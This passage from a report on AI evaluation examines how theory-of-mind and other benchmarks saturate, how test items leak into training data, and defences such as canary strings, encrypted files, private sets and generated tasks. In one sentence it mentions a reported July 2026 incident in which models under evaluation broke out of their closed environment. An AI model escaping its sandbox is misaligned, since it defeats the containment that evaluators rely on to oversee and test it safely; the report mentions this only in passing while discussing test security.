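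SimpleToM lacks the controls that Kosinski added to his stories. The main character is always unaware of the problem, so the right answer is always "no" to the awareness question and "reasonable" to the judgement question. A program that gave those two answers without reading the stories would get two-thirds of the benchmark right.

### How far scores have risen

The table's scores are percentages. For ToMBench, SimpleToM and CogToM, the scores at release and the human scores come from the benchmarks' own papers. For the other benchmarks, they come from Soubki and Rambow's survey, which doesn't name the best model for each benchmark. The later scores exclude models trained on similar items. Three come from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) and two from *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues,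 2026).

The last column comes from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 models the same 11,117 English questions from these eight benchmarks and one other. Five of the models, including Jev and Valen, choose from a list of options instead of writing text.

| Benchmark | Released | Best at release | Humans | Best later score | Best of 12 models on a subset, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
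| ToMi | 2019 | – | – | 77.0, Llama 3.3 70B, February 2025 (reworded items) | 72.4, GPT-3.5 |
| BigToM | June 2023 | 84.5 | 86 | 99.2, o1, February 2025 (re-checked items) | 89.2, Jev |
| Hi-ToM | 2023 | 58.9 | – | 83.8, o3, March 2026 | 64.9, GPT-5.6-Luna |
| FANToM | October 2023 | 26.6 | 87.5 | 54.7, GPT-4o, February 2025 (whole conversations) | 79.6, Jev (single questions) |
| OpenToM | 2024 | 52.8 | 92.2 | – | 61.8, GPT-3.5 |
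| ToMBench | 2024 | 75.3, GPT-4 | 85.4 | 81.8, o3, March 2026 | 76.7, Jev |
| SimpleToM | October 2024 | 84.1, o1-preview (behaviour only) | – | – | 75.1, Valen (all question types) |
| CogToM | January 2026 | Above 80, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max | – | – | 81.5, GPT-5.6-Luna |

BigToM is saturated. When it came out, the best model was already within two points of the human score, so models had little to gain from later exposure to its items. Some of the rise since then comes from better items. Kim and colleagues found incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM, had 510 people re-answer a sample of 600 items, and kept the 249 on which more than 90% of them agreed. GPT-4o answered 98.0% of those correctly. Faulty answers would keep even a perfect reasoner below 100%, which may be why the human score was only 86%.

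The original Sally-Anne test is saturated too. De Haan and colleagues gave it to the same models they tested on their altered stories, and all of them passed, with and without reasoning.

Models are close to the human score on ToMBench but haven't reached it. The best model score has risen 6.5 points in about two years, narrowing the gap from 10.1 points to 3.6. The human score is rough because it comes from 20 graduate students who completed the Chinese version between them.

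The best score on Hi-ToM has risen by about 25 points since 2023, but that gain overstates how reliably models do well. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting, 74.7% in Gong and colleagues' main comparison, and 69.3% at its highest reasoning setting.

FANToM shows how much the scoring rule matters. It looks as if scores tripled between 2023 and 2026, from 26.6% to 79.6%. But Chung and colleagues counted single questions, while the 54.7% from Kim and colleagues is the share of conversations for which the model answered every question correctly. The 26.6% appears to follow the same strict rule. There were about 17 questions per conversation, so a model that got 95% of the questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would get a whole conversation right only

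0.95¹⁷ = 0.42,

or 42% of the time. The strict score is therefore compatible with quite good answers to single questions. GPT-4o also needed help to reach 54.7%. It scored 11.1% when it answered directly and 40.7% when it wrote out its reasoning. Kim and colleagues' own method, in which the model keeps several guesses about a character's thoughts and weighs them against what the character does, added the rest.

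ToMi and OpenToM aren't saturated either, at least for models without special training. OpenToM scores seem to have risen by less than ten points, though the scoring differs between studies. ToMi is more surprising because it is the oldest of the eight benchmarks, and the checks in *XToM* suggest that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had seen some of it. Yet on Kim and colleagues' reworded version, GPT-4o scored 59.5% and R1 scored 68.3%, where guessing would get about 50%. Rewording would make remembered text harder to use, but in October 2026, seven years after ToMi was published, the best score on a subset of it was still only 72.4%.

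Trained models do better on ToMi, as Sclar and colleagues' 95% score showed. *OSCToM* (2026) reports 79.5% on ToMi and 76.0% on FANToM for its own trained model, but these results need checking because the paper also claims to beat an earlier FANToM result by 378 percentage points, which is impossible.

SimpleToM's behaviour questions remain difficult as well. Gu and colleagues added GPT-5 in a revised version of their paper, and it got more than 95% of the awareness questions right but did at least 30% worse on behaviour. Only o1-preview, an older model, exceeded 80% on behaviour. SimpleToM had been public for ten months when OpenAI released GPT-5, though the model's training data may have ended before SimpleToM came out.

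CogToM is too new to show how scores have changed over time. Its results suggest that many older types of task are close to saturation, since average accuracy on items of those types is mostly between 90% and 100%, even with weak models from 2023 included. But these are new items, mostly written by GPT-5.1, so the results don't show whether ToMi or OpenToM itself is close to saturation. On the types that Tong and colleagues added, average accuracy is below 60% for many items.

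No one seems to have published scores for the strongest 2026 models on any of the eight benchmarks. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither of which is its developer's best model. One reason is the expense and environmental impact of testing. De Haan and colleagues had planned to run benchmarks on newer reasoning models but reused older results because they judged both to be too high.

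In the October 2026 scores, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6% over the nine benchmarks, slightly above GPT-5.6-Luna's 70.9%. The same GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% on Chung and colleagues' SimpleToM subset, though Gu and colleagues had measured an average of 24.4% for GPT-3.5 on the full benchmark. This gap suggests that the choice of questions, the prompts or the model version affected the results about as much as years of progress would, so the similar averages may not mean that models failed to improve over those three years.

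GPT-3.5 also scored 78.1% on the CogToM subset. A model from 2023 can't have trained on a benchmark from 2026, so if the figure is right, a model can score high on CogToM without having seen it. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Whether high scores come from easier benchmarks

Soubki and Rambow suggest that models could score high without having seen a test, by using patterns that only a machine would notice, such as a word that appears more often in right answers. They reviewed 16 papers published since 2020 that introduced theory-of-mind tests for language models. Nearly all the researchers had checked that people could answer their items, but fewer than half had checked for these patterns, a step Soubki and Rambow call machine validation.

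Five of the 16 papers appear to report that a model beat people on at least one measure, and none of the five includes machine validation. Soubki and Rambow conclude that the tests with high scores are easier than the others, probably because of spurious patterns.

They then trained three small language models on part of each of four benchmarks and tested them on the rest. The models had 110 to 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If models this small do very well on a benchmark, its items probably contain a pattern that makes them easy. The models averaged 65.8% on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, 49.3% on its multiple-choice questions, and 61.3% on Common-ToM, a test based on real conversations. They scored between 92.8% and 96.7% on BigToM. On SimpleToM, they scored 100% on the awareness and judgement questions and 96.6% on the behaviour questions.

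Models didn't need to learn a subtle pattern to get perfect scores on SimpleToM's awareness questions, because the right answer is always "no". A model trained on the questions learns this almost immediately. But a model that has never trained on SimpleToM can't know this, so the constant answer can't explain why GPT-5 does well on them. Models don't simply have a habit of answering "no" to these questions either, since GPT-3.5 got only 36.5% right.

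Soubki and Rambow had no human score for SimpleToM, but guessed that models had surpassed people because they put the best model score at 89.5%. That score is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' figures. The best behaviour score they report is 84.1%, so even a model with 100% on awareness would need 84.4% on judgement to average 89.5% across the three question types, and they found that scores were lower on judgement than on behaviour. The 89.5% probably leaves out one of the question types or comes from a model that was given extra help.

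Other benchmarks are evidence against a simple link between patterns and high scores. Zhong and colleagues' rule gets 95% of Hi-ToM right, yet the best model at Hi-ToM's release scored 58.9%. They also found shortcuts in FANToM, which had the lowest score at release in the table. The untrained models evidently weren't using these shortcuts, or not well. OpenToM fits Soubki and Rambow's account better. Only its makers looked for spurious patterns and tried to correct them, and its scores have stayed low.

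The survey gives good reason to think that BigToM was easy from the start, which would explain its high scores even if no test items had leaked into training data. The evidence that spurious patterns made it easy is weaker, because the small models had trained on BigToM items and the large ones had not, as far as anyone knows. Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that the benchmarks with high scores may just be easier. They chose the four benchmarks for their experiment partly because scores on them differed, so the contrast may not hold for the other 12 benchmarks.

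A spurious pattern and exposure can also work together, as in the experiments that trained models on Hi-ToM.

### What else a harder item requires

Low scores can mislead as well, because a model may fail an item for lack of some ability other than the one the item is meant to measure. These extra requirements are called auxiliary demands. Hu and colleagues argue that as models improve, researchers must write more complicated items to find failures, and that the complications add auxiliary demands. A longer story requires the model to keep track of more text, more characters give it more to remember, and an unusual word requires vocabulary. Some items also require physical reasoning, which was Kosinski's point about the transparent bag.

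Psychologists have had the same trouble with children, since children who would fail the standard version of a task have shown some ability on simpler ones.

In ExploreToM, Sclar and colleagues found that models were unreliable at basic state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of where things are and what has happened to them, regardless of what anyone believes. If a model loses track of whether Beth salted the apple, it will probably also be wrong about what Diane thinks of the apple, even if it reasons about Diane perfectly. The search for hard stories makes this problem worse because it favours any plot on which the model does badly, whether the beliefs are hard to follow or the objects have just moved too often.

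The most striking low scores on CogToM are on tasks about what another person perceives. Median accuracy on these was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although the human annotators agreed on all the answers. Tong and colleagues conclude that models struggle to take another person's viewpoint. Some of the difficulty may instead come from having to picture a room from a written description, and they acknowledge that turning visual tests into text loses something. GPT-5.1 also could not write usable items for their Spatial Construction Task, so they took five groups of examples and had a program swap in other nouns. A model that misreads one of the five layouts will probably misread every copy of it.

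Auxiliary demands don't fully explain the scores on CogToM, though. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests whether the model recognizes that someone who has seen a thing knows about it. Children usually master the See-Know Task first, and it seems to require less of a reader than the hidden-emotions story.

The way researchers run a test can add to its demands. Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, scored 54.9% on Hi-ToM, while its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4%. R1's errors were concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. They call this a collapse of slow thinking and conclude that long reasoning harms performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks. But they had limited replies to 2,048 tokens for models that supported a limit. An English token averages four or five characters,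 so the limit falls in the same range as R1's errors. Many of those errors may be replies that reached the limit before giving an answer.

Gong and colleagues got another result consistent with this when they stopped a small reasoning model after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. R1 also did much better when they removed the 15 answer options, and its written reasoning suggested that it had been comparing options instead of working through the story.

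Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the auxiliary demands of each test, add control questions for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. They add that people deciding whether to use a model where mistakes could hurt someone may reasonably require it to handle every complication, while those testing for a particular ability need items that require as little else as possible.

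Some benchmarks already contain useful controls. Hi-ToM includes questions about where the object really is. In Gong and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered at least 233 of these correctly, compared with 107 of the four-level questions when it was allowed to reason, so losing track of the object can't be the main reason for its errors on nested beliefs. In SimpleToM, the awareness question is a control for the behaviour question. If a model answers that Mary doesn't know about the mould but predicts that she will report it, the error can't come from misunderstanding the can, the shop or the story.

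## Whether publication explains why benchmarks saturate

Eight theory-of-mind benchmarks, scored in different ways, are too few to settle whether publication explains rising scores. More evidence is available on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, including some whose items were never put on the web.

### Sixty benchmarks on one scale

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that saturated benchmarks share. They reviewed 61 reports that AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, kept suitable benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others, such as multilingual ones, to fill gaps. This gave them 60 text-only benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format and whether its items are public. None of the eight theory-of-mind benchmarks is among the 60. The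 closest is SIQA, which tests common sense about social situations.

Akhtar and colleagues use "saturated" in the usual sense, but call a benchmark stagnated if its best models are level with one another well short of the ceiling. They measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1,

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, or roughly how far apart two equally good models would land by chance:

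SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ].

In ordinary statistics, m would be the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would have standard errors so small that they would almost always look unsaturated.

The choice matters a great deal. Take a benchmark of 400 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%. With the square root, m is 20, so

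SE = √[(0.0475 + 0.0736)/20] = 0.078,

R is 0.03/0.078 = 0.39, which gives a saturation score S of 0.86. With all 400 items, the standard error (SE) falls to 0.017, R rises to 1.72 and S falls to 0.05. Akhtar and colleagues call scores of 0.7 and above high saturation and scores from 0.01 to 0.3 low, so the same benchmark, tested on the same five models, can fall in either band depending on how many items are used.

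When they checked this by counting all the items, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same one of five bands. The order is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the number of benchmarks called saturated depends heavily on the choice of m.

Counting every item and keeping the same bands wouldn't fix this. On MATH-500, the five best models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. Counting all 500 items would lower the index to about 0.14, which falls in the "low" band, although hardly anyone would call that test unsaturated. Using the square root of the item count, as Akhtar and colleagues do, has the opposite fault of understating differences between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart. That gap is nearly nine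 standard errors if every question counts, but only 1.2 with the square root.

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation. Some of the 29 have probably only stagnated, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling and doesn't measure the remaining room for improvement. LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues say that this looks more like stagnation than a finished task, but LiveBench still counts towards the 29.

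### Age and size

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports in its abstract that saturation increases with benchmark age. In the copy on a co-author's website, the raw trend is slight and not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. But in a regression that includes all the recorded properties, age and test size have the most consistent effects.

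Akhtar and colleagues attribute the age effect to cumulative exposure, meaning that developers keep optimising against a fixed target. They may be right, but the effect of exposure can't be separated from that of progress in models by looking at a test's age alone. A test from 2019 has been on the web longer than one from 2024, but it was also written to be hard for much weaker models. In the co-author's copy, they concede that the analysis does not directly identify the cause.

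If copies in training data were the main cause of saturation, the most widely discussed benchmarks should saturate sooner. In the study, heavily cited benchmarks do have higher saturation indices, but after adjusting for benchmark age, the link is weak enough to be chance (p = 0.12). How often developers' reports mention a benchmark makes no detectable difference (p = 0.73). These results are only slight evidence against publication as the main cause, because citations are a poor guide to how many copies a model trained on.

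The effect of size is partly built into the formula. More items make SE smaller, which makes R larger and S lower, even if the models' scores don't change. So the finding that large benchmarks are less saturated is useful evidence that a larger test can separate models that a small one can't, but it is very little evidence about whether models have seen the items.

### Four private benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they state in the abstract that public test data does not affect resilience to saturation. In slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets under "Myth Busting" and say that these sets have "no protective effect" once people know what the items are like. The slides don't give the number of private benchmarks.

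It was four, against 56 public ones. Suppose that withholding the items worked perfectly and none of the four was saturated. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated and four are picked at random, the chance that all four are unsaturated anyway is

(31/60) × (30/59) × (29/58) × (28/57) = 0.065.

So on a simple count, even complete protection would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which uses more information, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a moderate or even fairly large effect. The study didn't find protection, but it also didn't show that there is none.

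It is also unclear how many benchmarks count as private. The co-author's copy has 52 public and 8 private benchmarks, but it reports the result in the same words as the version with 56 and 4. Having eight private benchmarks would make the comparison somewhat stronger, though still weak.

Even with a larger private group, researchers would need to examine the scores themselves to learn how publication affects them, because the index measures how close together the top models score, not how high. If a leak raised the scores of all five leading models by eight points, the gap between them would stay the same and S would barely change. If only one developer trained on the leaked items, its model would pull ahead, S would fall, and the benchmark would look *less* saturated.

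### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case for the exposure explanation. In each task, a model must change the code of an open-source software project to fix a reported bug or make a requested change. The project's own tests, which the model does not see, check whether the new code works. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in August 2024, after paying engineers to remove faulty ones, and developers soon quoted scores on it in nearly every major launch.

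OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details the description didn't specify, such as a particular function name, or that checked for features it didn't mention.

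That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If they can't be solved from the description, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, is close to that limit, so the slow progress can be explained without exposure.

A model that solves one of the flawed tasks must have got the missing detail from somewhere else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and correctly guessed that it had been added in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question.

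OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every task. GPT-5 knew the answers and had 15 turns to draw out details, and a separate check looked for cases where it had revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of a task at least once. Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.2 was told that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a competent programmer could guess much of the fix from that. Gemini was given only a task's identification number and produced details of both the description and the fix, which it could not have inferred from the prompt.

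This establishes exposure for some tasks, but not how many tasks were affected or how much exposure changed the scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks from memory, those tasks would account for about six points of its score, and memory may have helped with ordinary tasks too. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure goes further than its evidence, because the company published no comparison with tasks the models could not have seen.

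It is also unclear whether publishing the *benchmark* caused the exposure. The bug reports, the fixes and Django's release notes were public before anyone turned them into a test, and model developers train on such code because they want models that can program. GPT-5.2's reasoning about the parameter mentions a software version, not SWE-bench. The classic false-belief stories had likewise been in psychology papers for decades before anyone used them to test a language model. In both cases, keeping the benchmark file off the web would have done little to prevent the exposure.

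OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the best score on Pro's public portion rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, when it found about 30% of that portion broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a model that had not seen the answers could score no more than about 70%, and a score of 80% would be a sign of exposure. But a task can also be broken because its tests accept bad code, so a high score is only weak evidence of exposure. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still report their own coding scores but now mention signs of memorisation in footnotes.

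In a 2024 study that Ganhotra cites, Riddell, Ni and Cohan measured the size of this association on HumanEval and MBPP. Models did between 32% and 62.5% better on the items that most resembled text in their training data than on those that least resembled it. Part of that gap is surely due to difficulty, since exercises that appear all over the web are usually simple.

### Tests that were kept back

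If publication were necessary for saturation, tests with withheld items should have lasted. Two prominent ones did not.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since reached 97.6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the benchmark in between and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Removing wrong answers raises the score that a perfect solver can get, but it can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

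"Withheld" here means withheld from the public. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems and their solutions, though Epoch kept some solutions from it. OpenAI's access would be a serious objection to a score of 60%, but it is a weaker objection to Astra's 97.6%. Astra missed only one problem in 43, so it must have solved nearly all the problems whose solutions OpenAI was never given.

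ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores models on unpublished games, though a company's computers necessarily receive them when its model plays. By the foundation's figures, the best score was 0.5% at the release in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in another, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage which information the model keeps available during a long game. Training does not explain the 37-point difference, because the same model got both scores on the same day. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is therefore the better measure of how fast scores increased.

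These cases show that a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about a year without its items being on the web, though they don't show that the models acquired a general ability. A developer can commission new mathematics problems or have software generate thousands of small games, and training on those may produce shallow generalisation that extends to the hidden items. Keeping the items secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train models for that type of test once its makers have described it, which they have to do for other people to interpret the scores.

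### Comparing published items with fresh ones

The causes can be partly separated with four scores. Researchers need two sets of items written in the same way, one published and one kept back, and two models, one whose training data ended before publication and one whose training data ended after it. Both models take both sets. Here is an invented case, in percentages:

| | Published items | Fresh items | Gap |
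|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before publication | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Model trained after publication | 90 | 78 | 12 |

The older model can't have seen either set, so its gap of 2 points means that the published items happen to be slightly easier. The newer model's gap is 12. Subtracting one from the other gives the estimate of what the newer model gained from exposure to the published items themselves:

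(90 − 78) − (60 − 58) = 10 points.

Scores rose by 30 points on the published items and by 20 on the fresh ones. Recall of particular answers can't explain the 20 points that both sets gained, but we can't attribute them all to ability either, because a pattern learned from the published items also helps with fresh ones. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with murder mysteries, scores on seen and unseen items rose equally, so comparing the two would have put the effect of exposure at about zero. The 10-point difference is therefore best read as the least that publication contributed, and its contribution could be as high as 30 points.

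The estimate is also imprecise. With 400 items in each set, its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points if the four scores are treated as independent. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks have enough items to give at least that much precision, but a handful of altered stories does not. Two models also differ in much more than their training data, so a single pair proves little, and it would be better to compare several models on each side of the date.

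Timing can also undermine the comparison. The older model's training data must have ended before the test items were published or, if the items come from existing sources, before those sources were published. A model that predates SWE-bench may well have been trained on the bug fixes in it. The fresh items are no longer fresh once someone sends them to a company's servers. The comparison also has to happen before the benchmark saturates, because once a model gets 99% on both sets, the gap is close to zero whatever it was trained on.

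GSM1k is an early comparison of this kind, though it did not include the older models. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic word problems that aimed to match GSM8K, a popular set from 2021, including in difficulty. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points in the revised paper, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Every model could solve many problems it had never seen. Exposure therefore inflated some scores modestly but did not account for most of the performance.

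Those models are now more than two years old, and grade-school arithmetic is too easy to reveal much about their successors. The matched set's makers also could not have known how much it would miss, since the evidence that training on reworded items raises scores on unseen ones came later. LiveCodeBench still uses the approach, dating its programming problems so that researchers can compare a model's scores on those from before and after its training cut-off. It is nevertheless highly saturated, at 0.77 on Akhtar and colleagues' index, so adding new problems has not kept the top models' scores distinguishable.

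Theory-of-mind studies have each made part of this comparison, but none has made all of it. No one has paired Kosinski's GPT-4 result with a later model and a matched set of new stories. De Haan and colleagues tested later models on new stories but not on the published ones. Strachan and colleagues used both published and new items, but none of their models predated the published items. For Sally and Anne such a model can't exist, because the story is decades older than any of these models. Researchers can only write new stories and give both sets to people to try to show that they are equally hard. Benchmarks published since 2023 are better suited to the comparison, because anyone can still run open-weight models released before them.

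## Tests designed to be harder to learn in advance

Comparing published items with new ones works only while the new ones stay out of training data. Researchers have tried to keep them out by protecting the files, withholding the items or writing them late, and replacing fixed lists with programs and games that rarely produce the same test twice.

### Marking and locking the files

The easiest protection to add is a canary string, a long random code that researchers paste into every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, at least one such document remained in its training data. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, counts a canary string as good practice for both reasons.

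The best-known code belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, many later benchmarks included the same code, so that filtering for it would remove their tests too. The post adds that several models can reproduce the code, including GPT-4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company doesn't filter for canary strings and relies on other methods. These models may have learned the code from blog posts that quote it rather than from the tests. But deleting every document with the code would have removed those posts too, so the models' developers either didn't use the filter or missed some copies.

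A canary string protects only the copies that contain it. Someone who retells a marked story in a blog post will probably leave the string out, and Wimmer and Perner's 1983 paper never had one.

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, recommend encrypting test files before publishing them. Researchers put the test in a password-protected archive and publish the password next to it. This wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat, but the software that gathers web pages for training doesn't enter passwords. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some of that software unpacks compressed files automatically. Encryption takes almost no effort and, unlike a canary string, works even if the model's developer does nothing to exclude the test.

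Jacovi and colleagues also recommend keeping example items out of papers and off the preview pages of dataset sites. This is hard for theory-of-mind researchers to do, because a reader can't judge whether Ullman's transparent bag is a fair test without reading the story. Jacovi and colleagues suggest showing a few sample items and assuming those will end up in training data, but Ullman had only two stories and eight alterations, so showing a sample would have meant showing the whole test.

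Encryption also stops helping once somebody unlocks the file and posts the contents. To discourage this, Jacovi and colleagues recommend a "No Derivatives" licence, which forbids people to distribute adapted versions. The licence works only on people who respect it, and it would also hinder legitimate work. If FANToM, NegotiationToM and ToMi had carried this licence, Chan and colleagues would have needed permission to publish their translations.

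### Private items and items newer than the model

Researchers can also keep the items off the web. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the defence each one gets past, and conclude that a private test set stops only the leak of the items themselves. A model may still have read the documents the items came from, practised the same type of item, or learned the outcome of an event it is asked to predict. It may also look up the answer during the test.

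An invented story about a marble has no real outcome to remember, so the main worry with false-belief tests is that models may have practiced on similar stories. Writing new stories and keeping them private does little to address this if someone still moves an object while its owner is away, because only the wording is new. Models that can search the web might also look up the answers. Cutting off network access usually prevents this, though Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models under evaluation broke out of their closed environment.

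Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from checking it for flaws. Kim and colleagues found wrong answers in BigToM, and Zhong and colleagues found the shortcut in Hi-ToM, only because both benchmarks were public. If the benchmarks had been private, they might still be producing misleading scores.

Some benchmark makers compromise by publishing the questions and hiding the answers behind a website that does the scoring. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a developer may still have people label the questions without realising they belong to a test. Researchers also tend to avoid the extra work of using the website. For five leaderboards picked at random, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per leaderboard whose developers cited the dataset without submitting results.

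Testing a closed model on a private set also makes the set less private, because the company receives every prompt. Jacovi and colleagues advise researchers not to test such models until the company promises not to train on the prompts. By March 2023, OpenAI had made that promise for some uses of its API but not for ChatGPT conversations. Researchers who follow the advice strictly may be unable to report results for the models most people use.

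Another defence is to write test items after a model's training cut-off, so that its training data can't include them even if they are now public. Jacovi and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't extend to the next model, so researchers have to keep writing new items. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, add that outsiders can't verify a closed model's cut-off, because its developer may have continued training on newer material. They also warn that new items may not match the old ones in difficulty. If scores fall after the items are replaced, either the old scores relied on exposure or the new items are harder.

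### Items from a generator

Musawi and Lu want a benchmark that keeps changing but stays equally difficult, is easy to renew, and gives no advantage to a model that has seen earlier versions. They propose testing models on the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". Any text can supply a new item, so no model can have memorised them all.

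Their results show that this isn't enough. With their simplest prompt and ordinary English words, GPT-4o got 82% of the items right with a shift of 3, 40% with a shift of 6 and 34% with a shift of 9. A shift of 3 is the most common on the web. Larger shifts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because with nonsense words and the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 16%, 20% and 18%. So it had probably gained from practice with a shift of 3, even though the texts were new.

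Comparing a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar shifts is more useful than the benchmark itself. The rule is the same for every shift, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on both. A theory-of-mind test generator such as ExploreToM, whose output other researchers soon used for training, needs a similar comparison.

### EnactToM: sharing knowledge in a simulated house

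*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) replaces questions about a story with 300 household tasks. Language models control two to four agents in a simulated house. Each agent must stay out of certain rooms, can send only a few messages, and receives some private facts. The agents succeed if every object ends up in the right place.

In one episode, a picture frame must be put on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent A knows this but is not allowed to enter the kitchen. Agent B knows that the frame is in the closet but is not allowed to enter the closet. Agent C can enter both but knows neither fact. A should tell one of the others about the cabinet straight away, because otherwise they can only guess where the frame should go.

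A spent the first 15 turns on other jobs. On turn 5, B guessed and told C to put the frame on cabinet 40. C did so on turn 10, and B and C then used up their messages assuring each other that the job was done. On turn 16, A finally sent the right number, too late for anyone to act on it. To do better, A would have had to realise that B did not know the number and would act without it.

Juneja and colleagues write such requirements in a formal notation. If φ is the fact that the frame is on cabinet 43, then K_B(φ) means that B knows it, from seeing it or from a message. K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows it. In 109 of the 300 tasks, the goals have three such levels, and in 79 they have two.

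A coding agent writes the tasks, a planning program checks that each has a solution, and two language models rate each task's quality. The agents then try the task with all the private facts revealed to everyone. If they still fail, Juneja and colleagues discard the task, because the difficulty must come from moving around the house rather than from working out who knows what. This controls for auxiliary demands better than most theory-of-mind tests do. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically unsolvable.

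To keep the benchmark difficult, the researchers showed the coding agent examples that current models had failed. These made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. When models improve, researchers can generate another round of tests from the new failures.

At the end of each episode, the agents also answer questions about one another's knowledge, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. The table shows the average percentage of runs in which the models completed the task and in which they passed the questions.

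| Model | Standard set, task | Standard set, questions | Hard set, task | Hard set, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

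Juneja and colleagues counted the last three models' missing runs as failures. Their headline result, that no model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts, is less striking than it sounds, because a model that succeeds in 3% to 8% of runs will rarely succeed three times in a row. The percentages and standard errors imply that each model attempted about 40 tasks per set, not all 150.

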